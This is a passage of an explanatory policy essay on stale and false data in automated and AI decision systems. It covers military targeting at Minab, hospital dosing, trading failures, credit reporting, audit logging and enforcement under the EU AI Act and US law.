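The House version was less prescriptive. Section 1502 would have created a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Section 1524 would have updated the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and extended it to AI systems that "materially influence operational decisions" about force. That wording could cover Maven, while many of the other proposals focus on weapons that choose targets themselves. The new policy would have had to address traceability, testing and human intervention, but the Pentagon would have written the details. Section 1089 called for doctrine on unmanned systems and required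 only compliance with existing safety and legal requirements.

Neither version, as Just Security and the Arms Control Association describe them, set a maximum age for target data or required an independent source. Congress could require each command to set an age limit for each type of target and block any target whose data are older than the limit.

### Legal conditions that a machine checks

Blycha and colleagues propose a more ambitious answer to the problem of speed, in which software applies legal conditions before each action an AI agent takes. Courts and regulators usually examine actions afterward, and an agent may take thousands before anyone asks a legal question.

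In their design, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, an independent registry would link each AI system and data asset to a person or organization legally responsible for it. Each system and asset would also have a "smart legal instrument", a legal document with conditions that software can evaluate while the agent is running. A clause could bring in the statutes, regulations and court decisions that apply at that moment. The design also includes a way to revoke an agent's authority.

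The proposal addresses a real gap. Blycha and colleagues explain that existing protocols can show that an agent had permission to use a tool, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether that person had the authority to grant the permission. A program could check such facts quickly. For example, if a purchasing agent may spend up to $10,000 and only for one company, software can refuse a $12,000 order or an order for another company.

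A staleness limit is just as easy to encode. The rule for a target record might be "If the target is a building and the last observation is more than 30 days old, block the strike."

This rule would have blocked the strike if the Minab entry had listed 2019 as its observation date, but would have allowed it if that field had held a recent date on which the entry was copied. A machine-checked rule therefore depends on verified data as much as the system it applies to does.

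Many legal duties are also harder to encode than an age limit. No simple formula can determine whether a commander did "everything feasible". The proposal includes both fixed rules, which always give the same result for the same inputs, and semantic evaluation, in which software would interpret what a condition means. But interpretation introduces its own errors. If agents take 10,000 actions a day, an evaluator that is right 99% of the time would misjudge about 100 of them. Some of these errors would block harmless actions, and others would certify unlawful ones as legal.

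A drafting mistake, such as writing "30 months" instead of "30 days", could do even more damage because every agent would apply it at once. Organizations could reduce this risk by testing new clauses on old cases and releasing them in stages, as Cloudflare now does with its own settings.

The law is another data source that can go out of date. If a court strikes down a regulation on Monday and the registry updates on Friday, agents could spend four days following a rule that no longer exists. The clause that imports current law would need a staleness limit, a check against the official source and a fallback for when that source is unavailable.

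Blycha and colleagues say the limits of their architecture include drafting, participants outside the framework and defense use, and they list empirical validation as an open question. An agent that never registers would be a particular problem unless other organizations refused to deal with it. For now, the idea is probably best used narrowly, with software enforcing conditions about dates, amounts, identities and permissions while people remain responsible for interpreting words such as "feasible" and "reasonable".

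### A specimen requirement

The following example combines several of these forms. It applies to an invented hospital system that calculates weight-based doses of one drug for adults and sends them to pumps.

The hospital accepts a dose error of up to 10%, which corresponds to 7 kilograms of body weight for a 70-kilogram patient. Each scale can be wrong by 1 kilogram, so 6 kilograms remain for changes after the weighing. If a patient's weight can change by up to 1 kilogram a day, the recorded weight can be at most six days old. The hospital would need a shorter limit for lighter patients or patients whose weight changes faster.

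| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Source | The scale sends the weight, its unit and the time of weighing directly to the chart. The software does not accept typed weights. |
| Staleness limit | The weight is no more than six days old when the pump finishes the dose. A missing time counts as too old. |
| Independent check | Staff weigh the patient again on a scale that a different technician calibrated. The two weights differ by no more than 2 kilograms. |
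| Action on failure | The pump does not start the dose and alerts a nurse. If a dose is already running, the pump continues at the last approved rate for up to 15 minutes while a physician decides what to do. |
| Override | A physician and a pharmacist can together approve one dose for one patient, up to a fixed maximum. Neither may approve a dose based on a weight they recorded. |
| Record | The hospital keeps both readings, their units and times, the scales' identities, the version of the rule, the result of each check, the dose, and the names and reasons behind any override. |

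If one scale sent 154 kilograms for the patient from the earlier example and the other sent 70, the pump would not start. If the patient were too ill to weigh, the physician and pharmacist could approve a cautious dose within the fixed maximum. Their approval would apply only to that dose, and they could not turn off the check for the whole ward.

The requirement takes staff time. If the hospital has 400 such patients and each weighing takes three minutes, two weighings per patient every six days take 400 × 2 × 3 ÷ 6 = 400 minutes a day, or almost seven hours. A hospital should find out whether it can spare that time before it buys the system. If it can't, nurses will probably learn to get around the check.

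The numerical requirements also can't cover every error. If a patient wore a heavy cast while being weighed on both scales, the two weights would match but both would be wrong. The hospital should therefore also require staff to stop the dose whenever they have reason to doubt the weight, even if it has passed every check.

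## How compliance is recorded and audited

An auditor may investigate a wrong dose months after a patient received it. By then the chart may have changed, and nobody checked the data while the software was using it, so the auditor has to rely on what the hospital recorded at the time.

If the hospital logged only outputs, the entry for the patient whose weight a nurse typed in pounds would read "770 milligrams, approved, 10:04". An auditor could see that the dose was high, but not whether the weight was wrong, the software had miscalculated, or the patient really weighed 154 kilograms.

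A log that refers to data without copying them can mislead the auditor. If an entry points to "the weight in this patient's chart" and a nurse has since corrected the chart, the auditor finds the new weight of 70 kilograms beside a 770-milligram dose calculated from the old one, and blames the software. The log has to record the value the software used or identify a saved version of the chart that contains it.

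| What the log holds | Entry for this dose | What an auditor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as they stood | 154 kg; 5 mg per kg | Whether the software calculated correctly |
| Provenance | A nurse typed the weight from scale 12 | Where the error entered |
| Observation time | June 11, 08:10 | The data age when the pump acted |
| Result of each check | Age: passed. Second scale: not run | Which check failed or never happened |
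| Versions | Dosing software 4.2; rule set 17 | Which other doses had the same problem |
| Override | Physician's name, reason and screen contents | Who accepted the risk, and what they could see |
| Time of each step | Recommended 10:03:50; approved 10:04:12; started 10:06:00 | How long the reviewer took, and how long was left to stop the dose |

The log should also include checks that passed. If it lists only failures, an auditor can't tell whether every dose since March has passed a check or someone switched the check off that month.

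Storage costs rarely justify leaving these fields out. A system that makes 1,500 decisions a second and records two kilobytes about each produces about 260 gigabytes a day, or 47 terabytes in six months. A large company can easily afford to store that much, although drone video would take far more space.

People who made a mistake may want to change the record of it, and a hash chain is one way to detect such changes. A hash is a short code that software computes from a record, and changing a single character of the record changes the code. If each record includes the hash of the previous one, altering an old record breaks the chain unless someone recomputes every later hash. An auditor who kept a copy of the latest hash would notice that too. Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, proposes audit trails that resist alteration and an independently governed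 monitor, but has not built or tested the design. Such a trail can only show that nobody changed a record after it was written, so it would not reveal that the weight was mistyped in the first place.

### Putting events in order

Fast decisions often involve several machines, and an auditor can only put their logs in order if their clocks agree. Suppose a database logs a warning about old data at 10:00:00.000, and a server logs an automatic approval 40 milliseconds later. If each clock can be wrong by 50 milliseconds, the auditor can't tell whether the server issued the approval despite the warning or before it. The order is certain only if the recorded times differ by more than the two clocks' maximum errors added together, which is 100 milliseconds here.

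The EU's 2017 clock standard for trading, RTS 25, required high-frequency traders to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of Coordinated Universal Time, so two such clocks could disagree by up to 200 microseconds. Knight Capital averaged about 1,500 trades a second, or one about every 670 microseconds, so an auditor could have used clocks this accurate to put most of the trades in order. If each clock could be off by a second, an auditor could not have ordered the roughly 3,000 trades within a two-second span.

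A wrong clock also distorts the measured age of data. If a sensor's clock is ten minutes fast, a ten-minute-old reading looks new and passes the staleness limit.

### What the logging and review rules require

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to monitoring after sale, and to monitoring by the organization that uses the system. Articles 19 and 26(6) require developers and those organizations to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act does not cover purely military systems, so these requirements would not apply to a system used only for military targeting.

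Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. These logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. This is enough to investigate a false match. But the logs don't have to include the input when the system fails to recognize someone, so an auditor may be unable to find out why. For other systems, the developer has to work out whether something like the date of a weighing is relevant.

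These duties don't apply yet. They start on December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The July 2026 amendment to the Act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards as one reason compliance had become harder than expected.

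Whether six months is long enough depends on how quickly people discover errors. If they discover errors at a constant rate, after 90 days on average, a log kept for 180 days still exists at the time of discovery in 1 − e<sup>−180/90</sup> = 86% of cases. But provenance records have to be kept for as long as the fact is in use. In Minab the false label had been in the database for about a decade, so a six-month change log would not have shown who created it.

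In finance, RTS 6 also requires a trading firm to assess its algorithms, governance and controls every year. Risk managers write a validation report, internal auditors examine it if the firm has any, and senior managers approve it. The SEC's market access rule requires a yearly review too, and the broker's chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place.

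Certification gives the chief executive a reason to ask questions, but it is weak evidence about the controls because the chief executive relies on reports from others. The SEC found that Knight's 2012 certification was defective, and even a proper one might have missed a counter that engineers had moved seven years earlier. A yearly review can also leave a new fault undiscovered for up to a year, so firms need other tests between reviews.

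### An electricity standard for data quality

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes standards for the power grid. Its standard on real-time data is a useful model because it combines the requirement, the evidence and the severity of a breach. NERC's petition for approval drew on reports about a 2011 outage in the Southwest and the 2003 blackout, in which control-room staff at an Ohio utility did not know that their alarm software had stopped working.

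| Part of the standard | What it contains on data quality |
|---|---|
| Requirement | A procedure with criteria for judging real-time data, a way to show operators the data's quality, and actions to address problems with whoever supplies the data |
| Evidence | The procedure, and proof that staff followed it, such as dated operator logs |
| Risk of a breach | High |
| Severity of a breach | Greater if the procedure lacks more of the required elements, and greatest if there is no procedure |

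NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives examples of data that a procedure might flag, including values outside a set range, readings not updated within a set time, and numbers entered by hand to override a sensor. Flagging these amounts to a plausibility check, a staleness limit and a record of overrides.

NERC at first rated the risk of a breach as medium. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves the standards, told it to reconsider, and in November 2016 NERC's board approved a higher rating, according to NERC's *Revisions to the Violation Risk Factors*. The rating and the severity level are both used to calculate any fine.

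In comments to NERC, the utility Southern objected that a separate standard would add little, because operators already have to demonstrate good data when they are certified and need it for other required assessments. But a sensor can fail a year after certification. FERC agreed with NERC that procedures for data quality would make the grid more reliable.

A late change in wording made the standard easier to satisfy. NERC's *Consideration of Comments* (2016) records that the drafters replaced "resolve" with "address" in the required actions, to match what they had intended. An operator who reports a broken sensor to its owner every week has addressed the problem, even if the sensor stays broken. This is fair to operators who can't repair other companies' equipment, but an auditor should also measure how long each fault lasts, because compliance alone doesn't show that the data improved.

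The standard also lets each operator choose its own criteria. So an auditor can confirm that a limit exists and that staff follow it, but may have no grounds to object if the limit is too loose.

NERC's *TOP-010-1* requires transmission operators to keep evidence on the quality of their real-time analysis for only a rolling 30 days, unless an investigator asks them to keep it longer. If problems take an average of 90 days to discover, as in the earlier example, the evidence would still exist in only 28% of cases.

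### Replaying past decisions

Records show what happened, but an auditor also needs to test whether the checks work. One test is to run recorded inputs through the system again. If the software recommended 770 milligrams in June but recommends 350 when rerun on the same inputs, something other than the inputs has changed.

To find out whether a false input caused an error, the auditor has to replay the decision with that input changed to its true value. Replaying identical inputs can't reveal that they were false, since 154 kilograms will produce 770 milligrams every time. If 70 kilograms produces a normal dose, the weight caused the error. The auditor can also test a new rule on old decisions. Applying a six-day staleness limit to a year of doses would show how many it would have blocked and how many of those were wrong.

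The replay has to use the time of the original decision. If the software checks a weight recorded last June against today's date, every old record will fail the staleness check. AI agents are harder to replay because they may have searched a website or queried a database that has since changed, and because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. The log therefore has to include every result the agent received, and the auditor may need to run each case many times to find out how often the model makes the same mistake.

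### Planting bad data

Auditors can also test the automatic checks by planting known errors in the system's inputs, as described earlier for human reviewers. A good set would include an old weight with a new timestamp, a frozen sensor, a weight in pounds, and two readings from the same scale labeled as independent. The auditor should report a separate result for each type of error, because software that catches every missing value might still miss every copied one.

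Planted errors can also help estimate how many real errors remain. If the checks catch 80 of 100 planted errors and 40 real ones during the same period, there were probably about 50 real errors (40 ÷ 0.8), of which about 10 got through. This assumes the planted errors are as hard to catch as the real ones. If auditors plant mostly obvious errors, they will underestimate how many real ones remain.

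The test data must never cause a real action, as leftover test data did at Knight in 2011. An auditor can run the test on a copy of the system, or mark the planted records so that only a final check, which blocks the action, can read the mark. The second method tests the live system, but the check must work every time to prevent a real action.

### Sampling ordinary decisions

Planted errors test for the faults an auditor has thought of. To estimate how often the system fails in normal use, the auditor can draw past decisions at random and compare the data behind each one with better evidence.

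Suppose the auditor checks 3,000 decisions and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)<sup>3,000</sup>. At p = 0.1%, that is 0.999<sup>3,000</sup>, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. In general, if n checks find no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 1 in 630.

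A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may still be too high, because a system that makes a million decisions a day could fail 1,000 times a day. To support a limit of 1 in a million, an auditor would need about three million checks without a failure, which people could not do by hand.

The result also applies only to conditions like those in the sample. Suppose 1% of the decisions came during outages, when the system relied on backup data. The sample would include only about 30 of them, and finding no failures in 30 checks supports an upper limit of about 9.5% on the failure rate during outages. If outages are when people most need the checks, the auditor should sample them separately. Similarly, a sample of targets from peacetime would have been weak evidence about the first morning of a war, when analysts were rushing to supply a thousand targets.

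Failures can also come in groups. If the 3,000 decisions used data from only 30 sensors, and a faulty sensor gives only wrong readings, the auditor has effectively tested 30 sensors. Auditors can also miss errors, and if they notice only 80% of the failures they examine, the limit rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 800.

### JPMorgan's missing trading data

Every sample has to come from a complete list. JPMorgan's trade surveillance shows what can happen when the list is incomplete. Banks run software that searches trading data for signs of market manipulation, but at JPMorgan some of the data never reached it.

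In March 2024, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fined JPMorgan Chase Bank $250 million after finding that it had failed to monitor billions of instances of trading activity on at least 30 trading venues. The Federal Reserve fined the bank's parent company $98.2 million, and in May the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, fined JPMorgan's securities business $200 million.

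Surveillance software that receives no data from a venue raises no alerts about it, so the venue appears compliant. To find the gap, auditors have to sample trades from the venues' own records, because even 3,000 random trades drawn from the surveillance system would include none of the missing ones.

Comparing message counts can also reveal missing data without anyone reading the messages. If a venue sent five million messages and the surveillance system received 4.2 million, 800,000 are missing. Numbering the messages at the source would also show which ones. Neither method helps with a venue left off the list of venues to check, so someone also has to compare that list with the firm's actual trading accounts.

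### Auditing secret systems

The public can't draw a random sample of military strikes because the logs are secret, but the Pentagon does publish some findings. *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026), by the British civilian harm monitor Airwars, describes a report required by Congress in which the Pentagon acknowledges these deaths from two attacks in Yemen in 2025.

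DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* that US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. Hudson (2026) points out in *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that no rule requires an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm.

Casualty counts also don't show what went wrong with the data. In February 2024, an American strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. That month, Central Command's chief technology officer said Project Maven's algorithms had helped identify the operation's targets, which numbered more than 85. For Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), reporters asked whether AI had contributed to the error. A spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used AI in the targeting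 process, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the officer had described.

The second answer may mean only that the spokesperson's office lacked the record. But Airwars had reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and found none that investigated the technology used to choose the target. If no log shows which software contributed to a strike, even an auditor with full access can't compare strikes that used AI with those that didn't.

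The bills in Congress would fill part of this gap. Senator Schiff's would create repositories for AI incidents and system failures, Senator Gillibrand's would require audit mechanisms for high-consequence uses, and the Senate's summer defense bill also included an incident repository. Just Security finds that the individual bills give little guidance on what information to keep, and that few specifically require reports of civilian harm. A repository of system failures might also have left out Minab, because Maven could have displayed the old entry as designed. To include such cases, the military would have to report any strike that relied on false data, whether or not the software malfunctioned.

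### Airwars' study of Somalia

In November 2026, Airwars tried to assess early military AI from outside. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compares alleged American strikes in Somalia before and after December 2017, when Maven's image-recognition software reportedly arrived at a base there. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes the counts. The last two rows below are based on those counts.

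| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Deaths if the earlier rate had continued | 25 | 60 |

Deaths more than tripled, but most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The other 19 deaths reflect a rise in that rate, which a few very deadly strikes could have caused.

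The share of strikes that harmed civilians is also uncertain. The reported fractions correspond to about 9 of 64 strikes before and 31 of 153 after. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time.

Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. This loosened a requirement of near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Lower-ranking commanders could also approve strikes. Either change could have increased both the number of strikes and the risk of each one.

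The counts also have limits. Airwars relies on local reports and sometimes uncertain attributions, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of its pre-2019 information, according to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*. The official figures are hardly a better check. The Intercept (2020) reported that, as of early 2020, Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia, although its internal documents tracked reports of at least 18 civilians killed or wounded in the first half of 2019 alone.

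Shabibi's main conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, is suitably narrow. The data don't show that it increased harm either, and the looser rules could be hiding a real benefit. A Palantir spokesperson told the reporters that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians, but the public data can't confirm that.

A better study would compare strikes from the same months, under the same rules, with and without Maven. Auditors with security clearances could do this if the military's log recorded which software contributed to each strike and how old its data were. They could publish totals, such as the share of strikes that relied on data past the staleness limit and the number of overridden warnings, without naming any target. The military could also publish the latest hash from its log every day. Auditors could use these hashes years later to confirm that nobody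 had rewritten the log, and the hashes would reveal nothing about the strikes.

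## How the requirements are enforced

If an auditor finds that a hospital's dosing software ignores how long ago patients were weighed, someone still has to make the hospital or the software company fix it. The four ways to do this take effect at very different times.

| Means | Example | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | A regulator won't let a company sell dosing software that accepts undated weights | Before the first dose |
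| Order to stop or recall | A regulator tells hospitals to switch the software off | Days to months after someone notices a fault |
| Penalty | A regulator fines the company | Often a year or more after the error |
| Liability | An injured patient sues | Often years after the harm |

Regulators fined Knight Capital more than a year after a failure that lasted 45 minutes, and fined Citigroup two years after its failure. Approval is the only form of enforcement that comes before a fast system can repeat its error. But a regulator approving software can't foresee that a nurse will mistype a patient's weight months later, and can only require an automatic block to stop such errors.

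Under *Article 79* of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by the European Commission, a national authority that finds a dangerous system in breach of the Act can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The company has at most 15 working days to comply, after which the authority can impose a provisional ban. A system that makes 1,000 decisions a day, 1% of them wrong, would make another 210 errors if the company took the full three weeks.

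Orders are more useful when the same fault can recur elsewhere. The software on the Boeing 737 MAX repeated its command within seconds, too fast for any regulator to react, but more than four months passed between the two crashes. After the first crash, the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual. It did not ground the airplanes until three days after the second.

### EU fines and dates in December 2026

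Nobody can yet fine a company for breaking the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the "digital omnibus", postponed those rules to December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act and to August 2, 2028 for regulated products, which probably include dosing software.

Many older systems will be exempt for longer. If a company lawfully sells one unit before the rules start, it can keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes. Tying compliance to design changes is poorly suited to data errors, because a data feed can go bad while the design stays the same.

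Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces the consolidated text of the Act, which sets these ceilings. For large companies, the higher of the two figures applies.

| Breach | Ceiling | Who imposes the fine |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses of AI | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover | National authorities or courts, or the EU's AI Office for the systems it supervises |
| Most duties of makers, sellers and users | €15 million or 3% | The same |
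| Misleading an authority | €7.5 million or 1% | The same |
| Breaches by makers of general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% | The European Commission |

The lower figure applies to small companies, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million can be fined at most €300,000 for breaking a duty for high-risk systems.

The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. Exceptions include medical devices and other regulated products. The office can inspect premises, order a company to keep its data and documents, and charge a company that defies it up to 5% of average daily turnover per day. At that rate, a large company would owe more than the 3% fine after 219 days (0.03 × 365 ÷ 0.05). The daily charge therefore does more to end a continuing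 breach than to punish a short one like Knight's.

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). By late November, it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The newest enforceable rules cover sexual images made without consent and the marking of AI-generated content (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), but neither these rules nor the Commission's powers apply to a false record in a dosing system.

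Enforcement also needs staff. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). As of mid-June, only nine of the 27 member states had named both of the national authorities the EU AI Act requires, and six had named none, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

Even when the high-risk rules apply, they will set only modest requirements for live data. Article 26 requires an organization to ensure that the input data it controls are "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. A mistyped weight is still relevant to calculating a dose, so an authority would have to rely on other duties, such as risk management, to punish a company for letting the error through.

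### Liability for an inaccurate credit report

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act requires companies that compile reports on people for lenders, employers and landlords to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy." The person in the report and federal regulators can both sue a company that fails to do so.

A person who sues over a report generally has to show that it was inaccurate, that the company's procedures were unreasonable, and that this caused harm. If the company was negligent, the person can recover the actual loss and legal costs. If it broke the law knowingly or recklessly, a court can award $100 to $1,000 without proof of the amount lost, and can add punitive damages.

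The best-known case about automated matching is *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2021. Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in 2011, but the credit report the dealer obtained on him listed his name as a match for one on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other people American businesses may not deal with. The dealer refused the sale. TransUnion's software had compared only first and last names.

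Checking a second field, such as birth date, would have removed most such errors. If 1,000 innocent people share a name with someone on the list and their birth dates are spread evenly over 50 years, about 20 of them also share the birth year, and probably none shares the exact date. Birth dates on such lists can be missing or wrong, so the software would still need a rule for those cases.

The lawsuit against TransUnion covered 8,185 people whose files contained a false alert, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million. The Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports the company had sent to businesses could sue over its matching procedures in federal court. It found that the other 6,332 had suffered no concrete harm, because their alerts had stayed in the company's files.

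Lawsuits are a limited remedy for errors in old data because a false record gives nobody a claim while it sits unused, which is when correcting it would cost the least. People can dispute an error before it does damage, but only if they know the record exists. The company then usually has 30 days to investigate, while a lender's software can reject an applicant in a second.

### When the operator is the state

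The AI Act excludes purely military systems and lets each EU country decide how far authorities may fine its own public bodies. A fine on a ministry would mostly move public money between accounts.

Individuals can be held criminally liable. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is guilty of a subordinate's war crime if the commander knew or should have known about it and failed to prevent or punish it. The doctrine applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. Bo (2026) explains in *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* that failing to verify a target is not itself a war crime, although a gross failure can be evidence of intent or recklessness. Bo thinks the failures at Minab were so apparent that the people who planned the strike would have difficulty denying both intent and recklessness.

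Bo wrote in March, before CNN reported that warnings had been overridden. Those warnings strengthen the argument mainly if one of them concerned this building. Responsibility was also spread over many people. An analyst who left the database unchanged, a reviewer who trusted it and a commander in a hurry could each have been careless without having the state of mind that a war crime requires.

Targeting platforms can flag old data and prompt users to get newer images. Bo also argues that if Maven was used at Minab with those functions wrongly configured, the military would already have violated its duty to take feasible precautions. This argument would be easier to apply, because a prosecutor or inspector could examine a setting more easily than a commander's state of mind.

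Investigations depend on the military's willingness to examine itself, and Bo notes that secrecy and opaque software make them harder. Punishment has been limited. The military disciplined 16 people, without criminal charges, for a mistaken strike in Afghanistan in 2015, and nobody for another in 2021.

Families in Minab also have no legal remedy like Ramirez's lawsuit. The federal law that allows negligence claims against the government excludes those that arise abroad or from combat. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Relatives sued the government and the companies that had built the ship's Aegis combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed both claims.

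Congress can enforce requirements by refusing to pay for a system until the Pentagon has tested it, or by withholding money from an office that owes it information. The defense law for 2026 withheld a quarter of the travel budget of the Defense Secretary's office until the Pentagon handed over unedited video of strikes on boats. Such a small sanction may not change a war plan, and cutting off a targeting system during a war could endanger the forces that depend on it. Funding conditions are probably most effective before a system enters service.

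### Whether a Pentagon directive is enough

Directive 3000.09 doesn't define "appropriate levels of human judgment." In a June letter with two other groups, ARI (2026) objected that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress. Two days later, in a memorandum ordering an update of the directive, President Trump told the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. The memorandum also called for "rigorous oversight" but didn't specify who would provide it, according to Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026).

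The department has a serious case for flexibility. According to ARI, it believes that falling behind an adversary would be worse than fielding AI before every safety question is answered. A force that observes and decides faster has an advantage, and autonomous weapons can keep working through jamming. The department can also revise a directive as quickly as the technology changes. Central Command altered Maven dozens of times after Minab without waiting for a law. If Congress had written the wrong data-age limit into law, commanders might have had to follow it for a year or more.

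The same flexibility lets the next Secretary remove those safeguards without telling anyone. A law would be harder to undo, but one that copied the directive's vague phrase would mostly make the vagueness permanent. The scholar Zaza Tsotniashvili told Small Wars Journal that a law without accountability mechanisms could preserve the appearance of human control while actual control weakened.

Congress could require every command to set data-age limits, specify who may waive them, and demand a report on each waiver, while letting the Pentagon choose and adjust the numbers. ARI's proposal to allow waivers with notice to Congress follows existing arrangements for cyber operations and covert action. Notice can arrive after a strike, so it would not protect the first building a commander hit under a waiver. But counting the waivers would show whether they had become routine.

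### Supplier, maker and user

Central Command carried out the strike at Minab using target data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Palantir makes Maven, software that may have been involved. Each organization can defend its part, and all three defenses could be true even though the target record was false. The agency can point out that its databases included instructions for users to update the records, Central Command that it used the official database, and Palantir that its software, if it was involved, displayed what the database contained.

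Private companies try to enforce these requirements through contracts. A hospital might require its data supplier to give the observation time of every record and to pay for harm from false ones. But suppliers usually want to cap their liability. Suppose a false record could cause €5 million of harm, the chance of one is 2% a year, and the contract caps the supplier's liability at €100,000. A €30,000 check that removed the risk would prevent €100,000 of expected harm but save the supplier only €2,000, so the supplier has little reason to pay for it.

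The AI Act requires some of these contracts. According to CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), the maker of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies tools, services, components or processes for it must agree in writing on the information and help the maker needs. The digital omnibus added fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaking this duty. Data isn't on the list of supplies the duty covers, but a live feed could well count as a service.

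Under Article 25 of the Act, a user also becomes legally responsible as the maker of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. If the company only adds its name, a contract can allocate the duties differently. But an injured patient never signed that contract and needs a law that identifies someone to sue.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive may provide a means of enforcement. It covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defects, without proof of negligence. It also covers digital services that a product needs to perform a function, and gives the traffic data in a navigation system as an example. Because the directive doesn't treat information itself as a product, the supplier of a single map file might escape liability while the supplier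 of a continuous feed might not.

American credit law divides the duties by role. The company that compiles a credit report must follow reasonable procedures to keep it accurate. A consumer generally can't sue a bank for supplying a wrong debt unless the bank has received a dispute through the compiler and failed to investigate it properly. A lender that rejects someone because of a report must say so and identify the compiler. This tells the applicant where to start a dispute, which nobody in Minab knew.

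For military systems, ARI proposes that vendors show, before the government awards a contract, that their systems meet standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability. Each system would come with a "model card" listing its training data and their gaps, the conditions in which testers validated it, its known failures, and the uses for which it is unsuitable. ARI gives the example of Maven's image recognition, which was trained mostly on Middle Eastern images and was at first of little use in Ukraine, a limitation that a model card could have warned buyers about.

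A model card would not have given any warning about Minab, because it describes training data and the school was in a live database. A useful certificate would also list each data feed, who maintains it, whether its records carry observation times, and what the software does when a time is missing. The maker is responsible for how the software handles a missing time. The ethicist Jovana Davidovic told Small Wars Journal that the more autonomous a system is, the more its developers' decisions determine what happens. The certificate would also need an expiry date, since software that changes dozens of times in a few months may soon differ from the version testers approved.

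### Deterrence and paperwork

A fine deters a company to the extent that the company expects to pay it. For a firm with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fine of 3% is €60 million. If the chance of a full fine is 2% a year, the expected cost is €1.2 million, which wouldn't justify spending €3 million a year on checking data. If the chance is 10%, the expected cost is €6 million, which would. Criminologists have fairly consistently found that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Companies may behave differently, but the finding suggests that how likely EU inspectors are to catch violations could matter more than the size of the maximum fine.

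In finance, losses are often much larger than the penalties. Knight lost 38 times as much on its unwanted positions as it paid in its settlement, so it already had a strong reason to avoid the error. Fines matter more when the harm falls on others, such as credit applicants or people who live near a target.

TransUnion's record is discouraging even there. In 2010 a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against the company over the same name-matching product. According to Justice Clarence Thomas's dissent in *Ramirez*, the company then made few changes. It still didn't compare birth dates, and instead began calling people "potential" matches. But this is only one company, and firms that improved their data after another company was fined don't appear in court records, so such cases can't show how much penalties reduce errors overall.

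Critics also object that penalties reward paperwork. When authorities set a fine under the AI Act, they consider the company's technical and organizational measures, its cooperation and whether it reported the breach itself. An inspector can verify most of these from documents. Suppose one hospital has a perfect manual and 2% of its recorded patient weights are wrong, while another has thin files and 0.2% are wrong. An inspector who reads the files would punish the second hospital.

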